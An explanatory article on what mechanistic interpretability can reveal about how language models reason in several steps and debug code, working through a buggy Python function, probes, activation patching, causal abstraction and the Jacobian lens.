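# How language models reason in several steps and debug code: what mechanistic interpretability can and cannot explain

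## How a language model works through a bug

A large language model is a neural network that receives text and predicts what comes next. By repeating that prediction, it can write an essay, a proof or a computer program, and programmers now routinely ask models to find and fix bugs. Anyone can inspect the fix, but the computation that produced it is harder to understand. A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, billions or even trillions of numbers that set the connections inside the network. Engineers do not choose these values. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that the parameters start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them after each of trillions of guesses at the next word to make the right word a little more likely. Researchers can read every parameter of the finished model, but they cannot tell from those numbers alone how it will respond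 to a new prompt.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to turn those numbers into an explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of how a model computes its output, whereas ordinary testing records only what the output is. Researchers measure what happens inside the network on a particular input, change some of it, and check whether the output changes.

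### A function that fails on negative numbers

The Python function below should find the item that comes second when a list is sorted from largest to smallest. For [7, 3, 5], the answer is 5.

```python
def second_largest(numbers):
    first = second = 0
    for n in numbers:
        if n > first:
            second = first
            first = n
        elif n > second:
            second = n
    return second
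```

The variable `first` holds the largest number so far and `second` holds the second largest. The loop checks the numbers one at a time. If a number exceeds `first`, it becomes the new `first` and the old value moves to `second`. If it exceeds only `second`, it replaces `second`. This works on [7, 3, 5], but the function returns 0 on [-5, -2, -9], where the right answer is -5.

Running the function by hand shows why. The middle column shows the run as written, and the right-hand column shows the run with both variables starting at minus infinity.

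| After processing | `first`, `second` (start at 0) | `first`, `second` (start at minus infinity) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 0, 0 | -∞, -∞ |
| -5 | 0, 0 | -5, -∞ |
| -2 | 0, 0 | -2, -5 |
| -9 | 0, 0 | -2, -5 |
| Value returned | 0 | -5 |

No negative number exceeds 0, so all six comparisons fail and the function returns its starting value. The loop is correct, but the line above it starts both variables at 0, which has the same effect as adding two zeros to the list. This does no harm when the true answer is zero or more, so tests with only positive numbers would never expose the bug. Starting both variables at minus infinity (`float("-inf")` in Python) avoids the problem because every ordinary number is greater than that.

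### What a solver has to do

Somebody who repairs this function without already knowing the trick seems to need five operations:

1. Notice that the result is wrong, by comparing 0 with what the task asked for.
2. Simulate the loop, keeping track of both variables as each number goes by.
3. Locate the cause, by following the returned 0 back to the line that put it there.
4. Choose a repair.
5. Check that the repair works, and not only on the list that failed.

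The last of these is easy to underrate. For example, a tempting alternative repair starts both variables at the first item of the list. The function then returns -5 on [-5, -2, -9], so the failing test passes, but it wrongly returns -2 on [-2, -5, -9].

This bug is harder to notice and locate than one that crashes the program. Python reports a crash, usually close to the fault, because the program has broken a rule of the language, but a wrong answer breaks no such rule. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) describes how a wrong answer arises: the program executes the faulty line, the line corrupts the program's state, and the corrupted state reaches the output. Nothing looks wrong until that last step, and the error message then points to the test, wherever the fault may be. The paper also quantifies the shortage of information. If the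 eight lines under the function's header were equally likely to be faulty, identifying the right one would take log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, and a verdict of "failed" alone supplies at most one.

Without a record of the run, the solver must work out the rest by simulating the program. Adnan and Kuhn offer a deliberately crude model of how errors accumulate. If a language model gets each step right with probability *a*, it gets *T* steps right with probability *a*ᵀ. At 98% per step, it gets all of fifty steps right only about 36% of the time. The failing run above has roughly eight steps (one assignment, six comparisons and a return), so the formula gives 85%. Real errors are unlikely to be this independent or uniform, but simulation does quickly become less reliable as programs run longer.

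This list of operations resembles both the design of one automated repair system and the way people debug. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) presents DeskCheck, a repair system with separate stages for exploring a codebase, localising the fault, repairing it, auditing the patch against the original complaint, and validating it. In the localisation stage, a language model reasons through the program's possible paths without running anything. For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) watched twelve experienced developers work on 17 debugging tasks over about eleven hours, and identified four steps: reproducing the bug, building a mental model of what the code does, developing a fix, and validating it. Building the mental model took up most of the work, and developers often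 started from guesses too vague to test and refined them as they went.

The list describes what a repair requires, but a neural network need not contain five matching parts, and it might not perform some of the operations at all. The bug in the second-largest function is a textbook error, and a model trained on many versions of it could connect "tracks a maximum, starts at 0" directly with "use minus infinity", without simulating the code. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys a good deal of evidence that models answer multi-step questions through similar shortcuts. The function illustrates the operations, but researchers need programs the model has not seen to find out whether it performs them.

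### Inside one forward pass

Before a model processes the function, software cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, numbers or punctuation marks. Each token occupies one position in a sequence, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, that researchers call the residual stream. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes it as a shared memory that every layer of the network reads from and writes to. At the start, the vector encodes little more than which token is at that position. The layers then add to it one after another, and a large model has dozens of them.

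Each layer makes two additions. Its attention module moves information between positions, and its multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position separately. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, layer ℓ computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where *h* stands for the residual stream across all positions. The plus signs matter to interpretability researchers, because they allow a researcher to treat the final vector as a sum of contributions and ask what each component put in.

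Attention is the only part that carries anything from one token's position to another's. An attention module consists of several heads working in parallel. For every position, each head computes three shorter vectors from the residual stream: a query, a key and a value. It then multiplies the query at position *t* with the key at each position *t′* up to and including *t*, and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

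$$A_{t,t'} = \mathrm{softmax}_{t'}\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_{t'}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here *d*<sub>head</sub> is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The head mixes the values according to these weights, multiplies the mixture by another matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at *t*. For instance, a head could use this process to bring information from the `0` in the function's second line to the word `second` in its last line. We can't tell from the formula whether a head in any actual model does this, so we would have to test the model.

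After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and software picks the next token from those scores. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The numbers the network computes at each layer and position are its activations.

A longer program gives the network more positions to work on in parallel, but no more layers. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass. The second-largest function does not need many sequential steps, because a network doesn't have to go through the loop in order if it can compare all the numbers with 0 at once and find that none is larger. The limit becomes a problem for programs in which each step depends on the result of the one before and the steps can only be done in sequence.

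### Writing the steps down

A chain of thought is the intermediate steps a model writes out before its final answer. On the failing list, the model might first write that -5 is not greater than 0, so both variables stay at 0, and then move on to -2. Every token it writes becomes part of the input to the next forward pass. A result from the last layer of one pass is therefore available to the first layer of the next, and a chain of *T* tokens gives the model *T* passes in sequence. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, point out that in a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, written tokens are the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to go through the written text.

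According to nearly all known theoretical results, transformers without a chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects results showing that a chain of thought lets them solve problems outside this class, and that a chain of unlimited length lets them imitate any computer program. Such results establish that suitable parameters exist, but not that training finds them.

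In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked what a trained model can do without its chain of thought. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it, and prove that a transformer without the content of its chain cannot exceed that ceiling, however it was trained. One of their test tasks resembles keeping track of a program's variables. The input is a list of up to 128 rearrangements of five objects, and the answer is the single rearrangement equivalent to applying them all in order. Small transformers that learned to write down the running result after each step solved the task at every length. When the researchers erased the chain, accuracy fell to chance. Without their chains, openly available models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points of accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. The drop shows that these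 models depended on their chains, but because the ceiling for those problems is unknown, it doesn't show whether another model could solve them without one.

Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which models did better after producing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, and infer that the extra computation may matter more than the text's content. A theorem by He and colleagues limits this benefit. A row of dots does not depend on any earlier result, so it adds positions that the model can work on in parallel but no further steps in sequence. Filler may therefore help a model get closer to a task's ceiling but cannot take it past that ceiling.

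Developers now train models to write long chains, and call the results reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gives an unusually open account of the method. The model produced 16 attempts at each question, and software scored each attempt on whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. For programming problems, the software ran the code against test cases. Training then made the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The score did not measure the quality of the reasoning. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while its chains grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens and came to include checks, second thoughts and fresh starts. The developers had not written any of these habits into the training, so there is no design document that describes how the model checks its work.

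### How much can happen without writing

In 2026 it became less safe to assume that a model must write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measures unwritten reasoning by blocking a model from producing any reasoning tokens before its answer. Its paper *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports such tests for 14 models on 43 benchmarks, some of them in coding, with difficulty expressed partly as the time a human needs. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can probably complete tasks that take a human 15 to 40 minutes about half the time without written reasoning. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to the limit of what the test questions can measure. Even so, the same researchers had earlier expected models to pass seven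 minutes only by 2028.

Subramani ran a simpler test that month, asking Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, chained factual questions that they had to answer immediately. One required a model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in that person's surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the national capital farthest down the Danube, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to zero. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Albert Einstein's birthplace, Astra scored 20%. Subramani puts the limit at about four or five steps for Astra and two or three for Sol. He does not present the tests as systematic, and recalling facts is a different task from updating variables.

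A change in design may be part of the explanation. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", in which the network sends its activations through some of the same layers more than once within a pass. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of computation in current leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. So the number of sequential steps in a pass is still limited. But a nine-line function with a three-item list is a small job, and a current model could plausibly diagnose it before writing a word, in which case only the activations would record how it did so.

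### The question

When a language model fixes a program that is new to it, which internal computations detect the wrong result, simulate the program's execution, find the cause, select a fix and check it?

"Internal computations" covers the activations in every forward pass, including the passes that produce a chain of thought, because each written token is the output of a computation that needs explaining. "New to it" excludes bugs that the model could fix from memory. There are partial findings to build on, such as a case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* in which a model's activations register a bug in code it is processing. Pan and colleagues nonetheless describe the mechanisms of multi-step reasoning as still "elusive", with no unified theory. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing a computation explain why a model produced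 one specific token, but changing `0` to `float("-inf")` takes several tokens, and the chain of thought before it may take thousands.

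## What would count as an explanation

Suppose a researcher reports that a language model "keeps track of `second`" while it works through the function above. This claim could mean four things, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Applied to `second` | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Someone can work out the value of `second` from the model's activations | A probe that beats suitable control tasks |
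| Used | Changing that value inside the model changes the answer as it would in the program | Activation patching and ablation |
| Computed in a known way | We know how the model gets each value of `second` from earlier quantities | A tested circuit |
| Predictive | The account forecasts the model's answers to new problems, including its wrong ones | Predictions on held-out problems, made in advance |

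Researchers can easily establish one of these claims and report another. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpretability researchers often describe correlations in causal terms. In its example, a model refuses some requests, and the activations at one layer predict the refusals. Refusal is therefore decodable at that layer, but the layer may not produce it, because something in an earlier layer might affect both the activations and the refusal.

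### Decoding the variable

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a chosen property from activations. To look for `second`, a researcher would run the model on many lists, record the activation at each number, and label it with the value `second` has at that point in the program. For [7, 3, 5] the labels are 0, 3 and 5. The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

Here *h* is the activation, *ŷ* is the probe's prediction, and training determines the values of *W* and *b*. The researcher then tests the probe on lists not used in training.

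A probe can score well even if the model hasn't computed `second`. Because the value of `second` never falls as the loop runs, a probe could guess it fairly well from an activation's position in the list. A flexible probe might also compute the value itself from traces of the raw numbers. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed training the same kind of probe on a control task, with random labels that only the probe itself could learn. They subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. In part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than neural-network probes of similar accuracy.

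A control rules out only the alternative explanation it was designed to test. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a chain of thought will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the chain, so a probe could score well from position alone. To test this, one control shuffles the labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.263 in a Qwen model and 0.284 in a Llama model, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

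The same control would work for `second`, but it wouldn't be enough. On lists of positive numbers, the final value of `second` always equals the second-largest item, so a probe could be detecting that item rather than the program's variable. Lists of negative numbers would distinguish these possibilities, because the bug keeps `second` at 0.

Hou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, used probes on a close relative of this problem. They gave GPT-2, a small early model, 16 numbers and asked for the *k*-th smallest. They assumed that a proper solution follows a reasoning tree, in which the *k* smallest numbers are the leaves and the answer is the root. Then they looked for that tree in the attention weights at the last position, averaged over all heads in each layer. For each number, the probe had to say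 whether it belonged in the tree and, if so, at what height. Hou and colleagues compared the probe's score *F* with its score on a randomly initialised network:

$$S = \frac{F_{\text{trained}} - F_{\text{random}}}{1 - F_{\text{random}}}$$

A score of 0 means the trained model's attention held no more information about the tree than a random network's, and 1 means the probe recovered the tree perfectly. Before training on the task, GPT-2 never got the answer right, and for *k* = 2 the two scores were 0.06 and 0.21. After training, it was right 99.4% of the time, and the scores were 0.94 and 0.98. The lower layers picked out the *k* smallest numbers, but the probe couldn't reliably find the answer among them until the tenth of the twelve layers.

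Hou and colleagues concluded that the model reasons its way up the tree, but the probe scores alone can't establish that. Attention weights show which positions a head draws on, but not what the network does with the information, such as how it decides that 3 is smaller than 5. Their results for a larger model, LLaMA 7B, also show that a probe's score can be a poor guide to performance. On school science questions, the probe identified the relevant statements almost perfectly (0.97), yet the model chose the right answer only 56% of the time. On logic puzzles with 24 statements, the probe scored just 0.09 on the same measure, although the model was right 86% of the time.

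They tested whether GPT-2 needed these attention heads. Removing the 10% of heads that focused most sharply on numbers of a particular rank caused a large drop in accuracy, whereas removing 40% of the heads that focused on positions in the list made little difference. The rank-focused heads therefore matter, but removing a head removes everything it does, so the experiment can't show that the model relied on the tree in particular. They did not repeat the test on LLaMA. Their method also covers only one-token answers, which excludes problems that need a chain of thought.

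### Testing whether the model uses it

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that sentence representations sometimes encode linguistic properties that are irrelevant to the model's task. A model could easily encode `second` without using it, too. A transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so if it finds the answer at the end of the list by comparing all the numbers at once, it may make the same comparison at every earlier number. Those earlier positions would then contain correct values for `second` that no later computation uses.

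Activation patching can detect this. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure. A researcher runs the model on one prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on a similar prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones, and sees how the output changes. For `second`, suitable lists would be [7, 3, 2, 5] and [7, 6, 2, 5]. After the loop processes the 2, `second` is 3 for the first list and 6 for the second. The function returns 5 for the first list and 6 for the second.

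The researcher runs the model on [7, 3, 2, 5] but, at the 2, replaces the part of the activation that the probe reads with its counterpart from the other run. Both lists have a 2 at that position, so the patch can't work simply by copying in a different input number from there. If later steps use the stored value, the answer should change from 5 to 6. A patch from [7, 4, 2, 5] should change nothing, because the final 5 replaces a stored 4 just as it replaces a stored 3.

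A patch can change a model's output without showing that the model uses the information the patch targets. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this hint raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh tested whether the models used the hint again when they explained their answers. In one model, a direction in the activations encoded the hint almost perfectly (R² of 0.95), and editing the activations along it affected the output more than editing along a comparable random direction. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about the hint, produced 61 to 76% of the same effect. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that use of the hint is "not established", since the model might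 use it by a route the experiment didn't test.

### Necessity, sufficiency and causal abstraction

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails without it. It is sufficient if restoring it alone brings the behaviour back. For example, a model might be asked whether an item costs between $5 and $10, a question adapted from a task in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the model makes two comparisons and answers "yes" only if both hold.

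| Price | Above $5? | Below $10? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | yes | yes | yes |
| $3 | no | yes | no |
| $12 | yes | no | no |

To test whether the comparison "above $5?" is necessary, a researcher can run the model on $7 but replace the comparison's result with the one from the $3 run. The answer becomes "no", so the comparison was necessary. To test sufficiency, the researcher can run the model on $3 and patch in the result from the $7 run. The answer becomes "yes". The same patch would not change the answer in the $12 run, because the other comparison still fails. Whether a component counts as sufficient therefore depends on which prompts the researcher compares.

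Redundancy causes the opposite problem. If either of two components can do a job, removing one may not change the model's behaviour, so a component that was doing the job can appear to do nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda discuss attention heads that take over when others fail, and cite one study in which these backup heads compensated for about 70% of the lost effect.

Causal abstraction is a stricter test that applies to a whole description of the computation. The description is correct if changing one of its variables has the same consequences as making the corresponding change inside the network. Suppose we patch the result of "above $5?" from the $12 run into the $3 run. The network answers "no" to each prompt on its own, but the description predicts "yes" after the patch, because both comparisons now hold. If the patch had carried over the price itself, the answer would have stayed "no",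 so a "yes" is hard to explain unless the network stores the result of the comparison.

Researchers make many such swaps and count how often the network's answer matches the prediction. They also have to find which part of the activation holds each variable, and the test is worthless if that search has too much freedom. Barez and colleagues cite a result that a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network, even one with random parameters, to a chosen description.

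### From variables to algorithms

In a 2026 review of *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind distinguished methods that find a model's variables from methods that find its algorithms. A model working out (3 + 4) × 2, for example, would naturally represent a 7 somewhere, although 7 appears in neither the question nor the answer. Finding that 7 and showing that it affects the answer gives a variable-level explanation, which identifies the intermediate quantities the model represents and uses. An algorithm-level explanation would also cover how the network adds 3 to 4 and doubles the result.

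Nanda classifies the paper's main tool, the Jacobian lens, as a tool for studying variables. It translates activations into words. Researchers can use it to watch and change the variables, but it reveals little else about how the model computes them. The boundary between variables and procedures is not perfectly sharp, since a variable could record which procedure the model is about to run. Nanda's team reports preliminary signs of this in a Qwen model processing ambiguous sentences.

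An explanation that identifies the variable `second` inside a model can still leave out how the model computes it. The model might follow the loop, comparing each new number with the stored values and updating them. Or it might look back over all the numbers so far and pick the second largest. On lists of positive numbers, both procedures give the same value of `second` from the second item onwards, so a probe can't distinguish them. Patching the value at the end of the list doesn't help, because it changes the answer in both cases. The researcher has to patch an earlier value and check whether the next one changes. It should change if the model follows the loop, and stay the same if the model recomputes `second` from the list each time.

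To establish a full circuit, a researcher needs several results that agree. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the evidence is strong when patching the circuit restores the behaviour, ablating it destroys the behaviour, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) gives an algorithm-level account of a transformer trained on one symbolic reasoning task. The network finds the next step by moving up a tree one level per layer, and the paper identifies attention heads that make the move. We would want the same kind of account for `second`. Barez and colleagues write, however, that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour, and that other circuits may also fit.

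### Predicting new cases

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve some other practical goal. A circuit can do well on ordinary tests without meeting this standard. The paper cites evidence that circuits can match a model's average behaviour on a dataset but match its behaviour on individual inputs poorly.

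The rival accounts of `second` lead to different predictions about what the model will say the faulty function returns for [-5, -2, -9]. If the model picks the second-largest number in the list, it will wrongly answer -5, and if it follows the loop, it will answer 0. A model that follows the loop within a single forward pass should fail on lists that need more successive updates than it has layers. If a researcher writes down these predictions before testing, a correct one is some evidence for the account behind it, because the test could have shown it to be wrong.

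Huang and colleagues tested whether knowing a mechanism helps predict a model's mistakes. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five kinds of task, then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the solution. For instance, replacing dollar signs with lira signs in the price question cut accuracy from 96% to 91%. To predict which answers would be wrong, they took a variable such as a price comparison from the new prompt and patched it into prompts the model had already answered correctly. If the resulting answers matched the high-level description, they predicted that the model would answer the new prompt correctly.

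On the original price questions, the patching method scored 0.907 and an ordinary probe at the last token of the prompt scored 0.955, where 0.5 is chance. When the questions used lira signs, the probe's score fell to 0.627, while the patching method's fell only to 0.856. Across ten such changes to the five tasks, the patching method did best on eight. I would give the lira result more weight than the overall ranking, because it shows that a decodable signal can fail when a question looks slightly unfamiliar.

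Huang and colleagues found that some early-layer representations strongly affected the output but were poor predictors of whether the final answer would be right, probably because the model computes them correctly even when the final answer is wrong. A model's confidence can also predict its mistakes without identifying a mechanism, and did so with a score of 0.935 on the original prompts of one task. The patching method needs a known mechanism to start from, and on the original questions of MMLU, an exam that mixes many subjects, it predicted mistakes no better than confidence did. It also predicts only that an answer will be wrong, whereas a full account of debugging should predict which wrong answer the model will give.

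### Scoring an explanation of reasoning

Barez and colleagues propose scoring explanations on five dimensions: attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Attribution faithfulness is the match between the importance a method assigns to a component and the effect of actually intervening on it. Causal validity puts numbers on necessity and sufficiency. If *M* is the model's average performance on a task,

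$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M_{\text{without circuit}}}{M}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{M_{\text{circuit only}}}{M}$$

If a model diagnoses 90% of the bugs in a test set, but only 30% when researchers ablate a proposed circuit and 60% when they disable everything else, both scores are 0.67. Causal validity also includes specificity, which is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by its total effect on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a "debugging circuit" also ruins the model's ability to summarise a news story, the circuit probably does something more general than debugging.

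Completeness and stability matter for reasoning because a model may not solve every problem in the same way. One measure of completeness is the share of prompts on which intervening on the circuit has a meaningful effect. A low share can reveal that the circuit handles only the easy bugs. One test of stability is to reword the prompt without changing its meaning. For code, a researcher could rename `second` to `b`. This doesn't change what the program does, so an explanation that holds only under the old name may be about the word `second` rather than the code's behavior.

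One test of human interpretability is whether people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better with the explanation than without it. This test comes closest to the predictive claim, although the result also depends on who reads the explanation. The causal scores don't require anyone to know the algorithm, so a circuit could be perfectly necessary and sufficient even if nobody can say what it computes. Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point and acknowledge that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis. They also warn that a method that excels at factual recall may perform poorly on reasoning, so it would need separate tests on tasks such as debugging.

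## Reading intermediate results inside a single pass

Implicit reasoning means combining several facts or steps inside the activations without writing any of them down. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. A person would probably think of a spider first. If the model also takes that step, it does so in its activations, since the word "spider" appears in neither the sentence nor the answer. A model that follows `second` through a loop before writing anything would also need intermediate results in its activations.

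The model might answer without representing the spider, because training text that often mentions webs near eight legs could teach it to connect the two directly. In some of the experiments Pan and colleagues survey, early layers identified the linking entity and later layers used it to complete the inference. In others, models answered without forming any detectable representation of the linking entity, and their performance fell by nearly a factor of three once researchers removed these shortcuts. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence of implicit reasoning. Better evidence comes from finding the hidden step, changing it, and seeing the answer change to match.

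The most extensive work of this kind is Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Wes Gurnee and colleagues published in July 2026. They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read and edit hidden steps in several Claude models.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The simplest way to translate an activation into words is the logit lens. It applies the model's last step, a rescaling followed by the fixed matrix *W*<sub>U</sub> that scores every token, to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

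$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

This works fairly well near the end of the network and badly near the start. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows, and only the last layers have to match *W*<sub>U</sub>. Applying *W*<sub>U</sub> to an early layer can therefore misread what is stored there.

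The J-lens adds a translation step. Let *h*<sub>ℓ,t</sub> be the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, and let *h*<sub>L,t′</sub> be the residual stream at the last layer and at the same or a later position *t′*. If a researcher adds a small vector δ to the first, the second shifts by approximately

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The matrix in front of δ is the Jacobian. Each entry is the rate at which one number in the final vector changes as one number in the earlier vector changes.

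On a single prompt, this matrix mixes two things: the model's general tendency to say a word, and the use it is making of the concept at that moment. In the sentence about webs, for example, a nudge towards "spider" should make "8" more likely. In a sentence about pest control it might make "poison" more likely. Such effects vary from prompt to prompt, but in all of them the nudge should make the model somewhat readier to say "spider". To isolate that common part, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over positions and over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

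$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over all prompts and all positions } t \le t'$$

This gives one square matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers that remain. The model's usual last step then produces the words:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring tokens are the ones that the activation, on average, makes the model more likely to output now or later. Replacing *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> with the identity matrix, which leaves the activation unchanged, gives the logit lens.

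The words "or later" matter because a model can retrieve a fact well before it outputs it. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves facts about Jordan at the token "Jordan", before the rest of the sentence shows which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word at that point but likely to appear further on, so a method based only on the next word may miss it. In Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens that ignored later positions did only slightly better than the logit lens.

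A third method, the tuned lens, also uses one matrix per layer, but trains it to predict the model's final output. This makes it the best of the three at predicting the next token and the worst at revealing hidden steps. Nanda explains that a trained predictor learns everything that usually follows from a concept, including conclusions the model has yet to reach. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that further processing. The difference shows up in a question whose hidden step is Mars and whose answer is red. Anthropic numbers layers from 0 to 100, as a percentage of the model's depth.

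| Method | Matrix applied before *W*<sub>U</sub> | Top words on the Mars question |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Meaningless fragments before layer 58, then "Mars" and "red" |
| Tuned lens | Trained to predict the output | "red" from layer 38 onwards |
| J-lens | Averaged Jacobian | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

Across six sets of prompts with known hidden steps, the J-lens recovered more of those steps than either alternative. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on two-hop questions, which need one hidden step, and by a larger margin on tasks such as arithmetic and planning a rhyme. *J-Space* (2026) repeated the spider example on a small open model, Gemma 3 4B. The J-lens ranked "spiders" first at layers 22 to 24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26.

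### Swapping a spider for an ant

So far this shows only that the spider is decodable. To find out whether the model uses it, Gurnee and colleagues edited it.

For each token in the vocabulary, the lens supplies a direction in the residual stream, its J-lens vector (a row of the matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>). Suppose *v*<sub>s</sub> is the vector for "spider" and *v*<sub>t</sub> the vector for "ant". The coordinate swap measures how much of each the activation contains, exchanges the two amounts and leaves everything else alone:

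$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad V = [\,v_s\;\; v_t\,]$$

Here *V*⁺, the pseudoinverse of *V*, gives the two amounts *c*, and σ swaps them. An activation with 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant" ends up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant". Gurnee and colleagues made this swap at every token position over a band of layers, and Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from 8 to 6.

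They then tried 50 two-hop questions, replacing the hidden step in each with a random alternative of the same kind. They counted a swap as a success only if the model's top answer became the correct one for the new concept. Swaps succeeded on 54% of the questions in Claude Haiku 4.5 and on 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. An edit that merely damaged the model would rarely produce the right number of legs for an ant. The way the lens was built doesn't explain the result either, because J-lens vectors are directions that make a model say particular words, so an edit towards "ant" might well have made it say "ant" instead of 6.

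The hidden step can also be a plan or a decision. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued with a line ending in "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" before the model began writing that second line. Swapping it for "light" changed the ending to "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had affected the word before it. In another prompt, the model had to choose between A and B by deciding whether to repeat or switch its previous choice. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and swapping them reversed the choice. Nanda writes that he has basically no good alternative explanation for the A/B result.

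### Ruling out simpler explanations

Two-hop questions leave more doubt about whether the model computes an intermediate result. Nanda considers a model asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne. Instead of going from champagne to France and then to Paris, the model could work out in parallel that the topic is French and that the answer should be a capital, and add the two together to get Paris. The "France" vector would then mainly represent Frenchness in general, which is equally part of "Paris". Alternatively, the two vectors might point in similar directions, so that swapping "France" also swaps some of "Paris".

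Under both alternatives, swapping the hidden step and swapping the answer should start to work at about the same depth. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by restricting the swaps to different ranges of layers. Swaps of the hidden step took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, as expected if the model works out France before Paris. Nanda accepts this as evidence against both alternatives. But when he repeated the work on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, he found some prompts on which the two kinds of swap were about equally effective. Some models may therefore use the parallel route for some questions.

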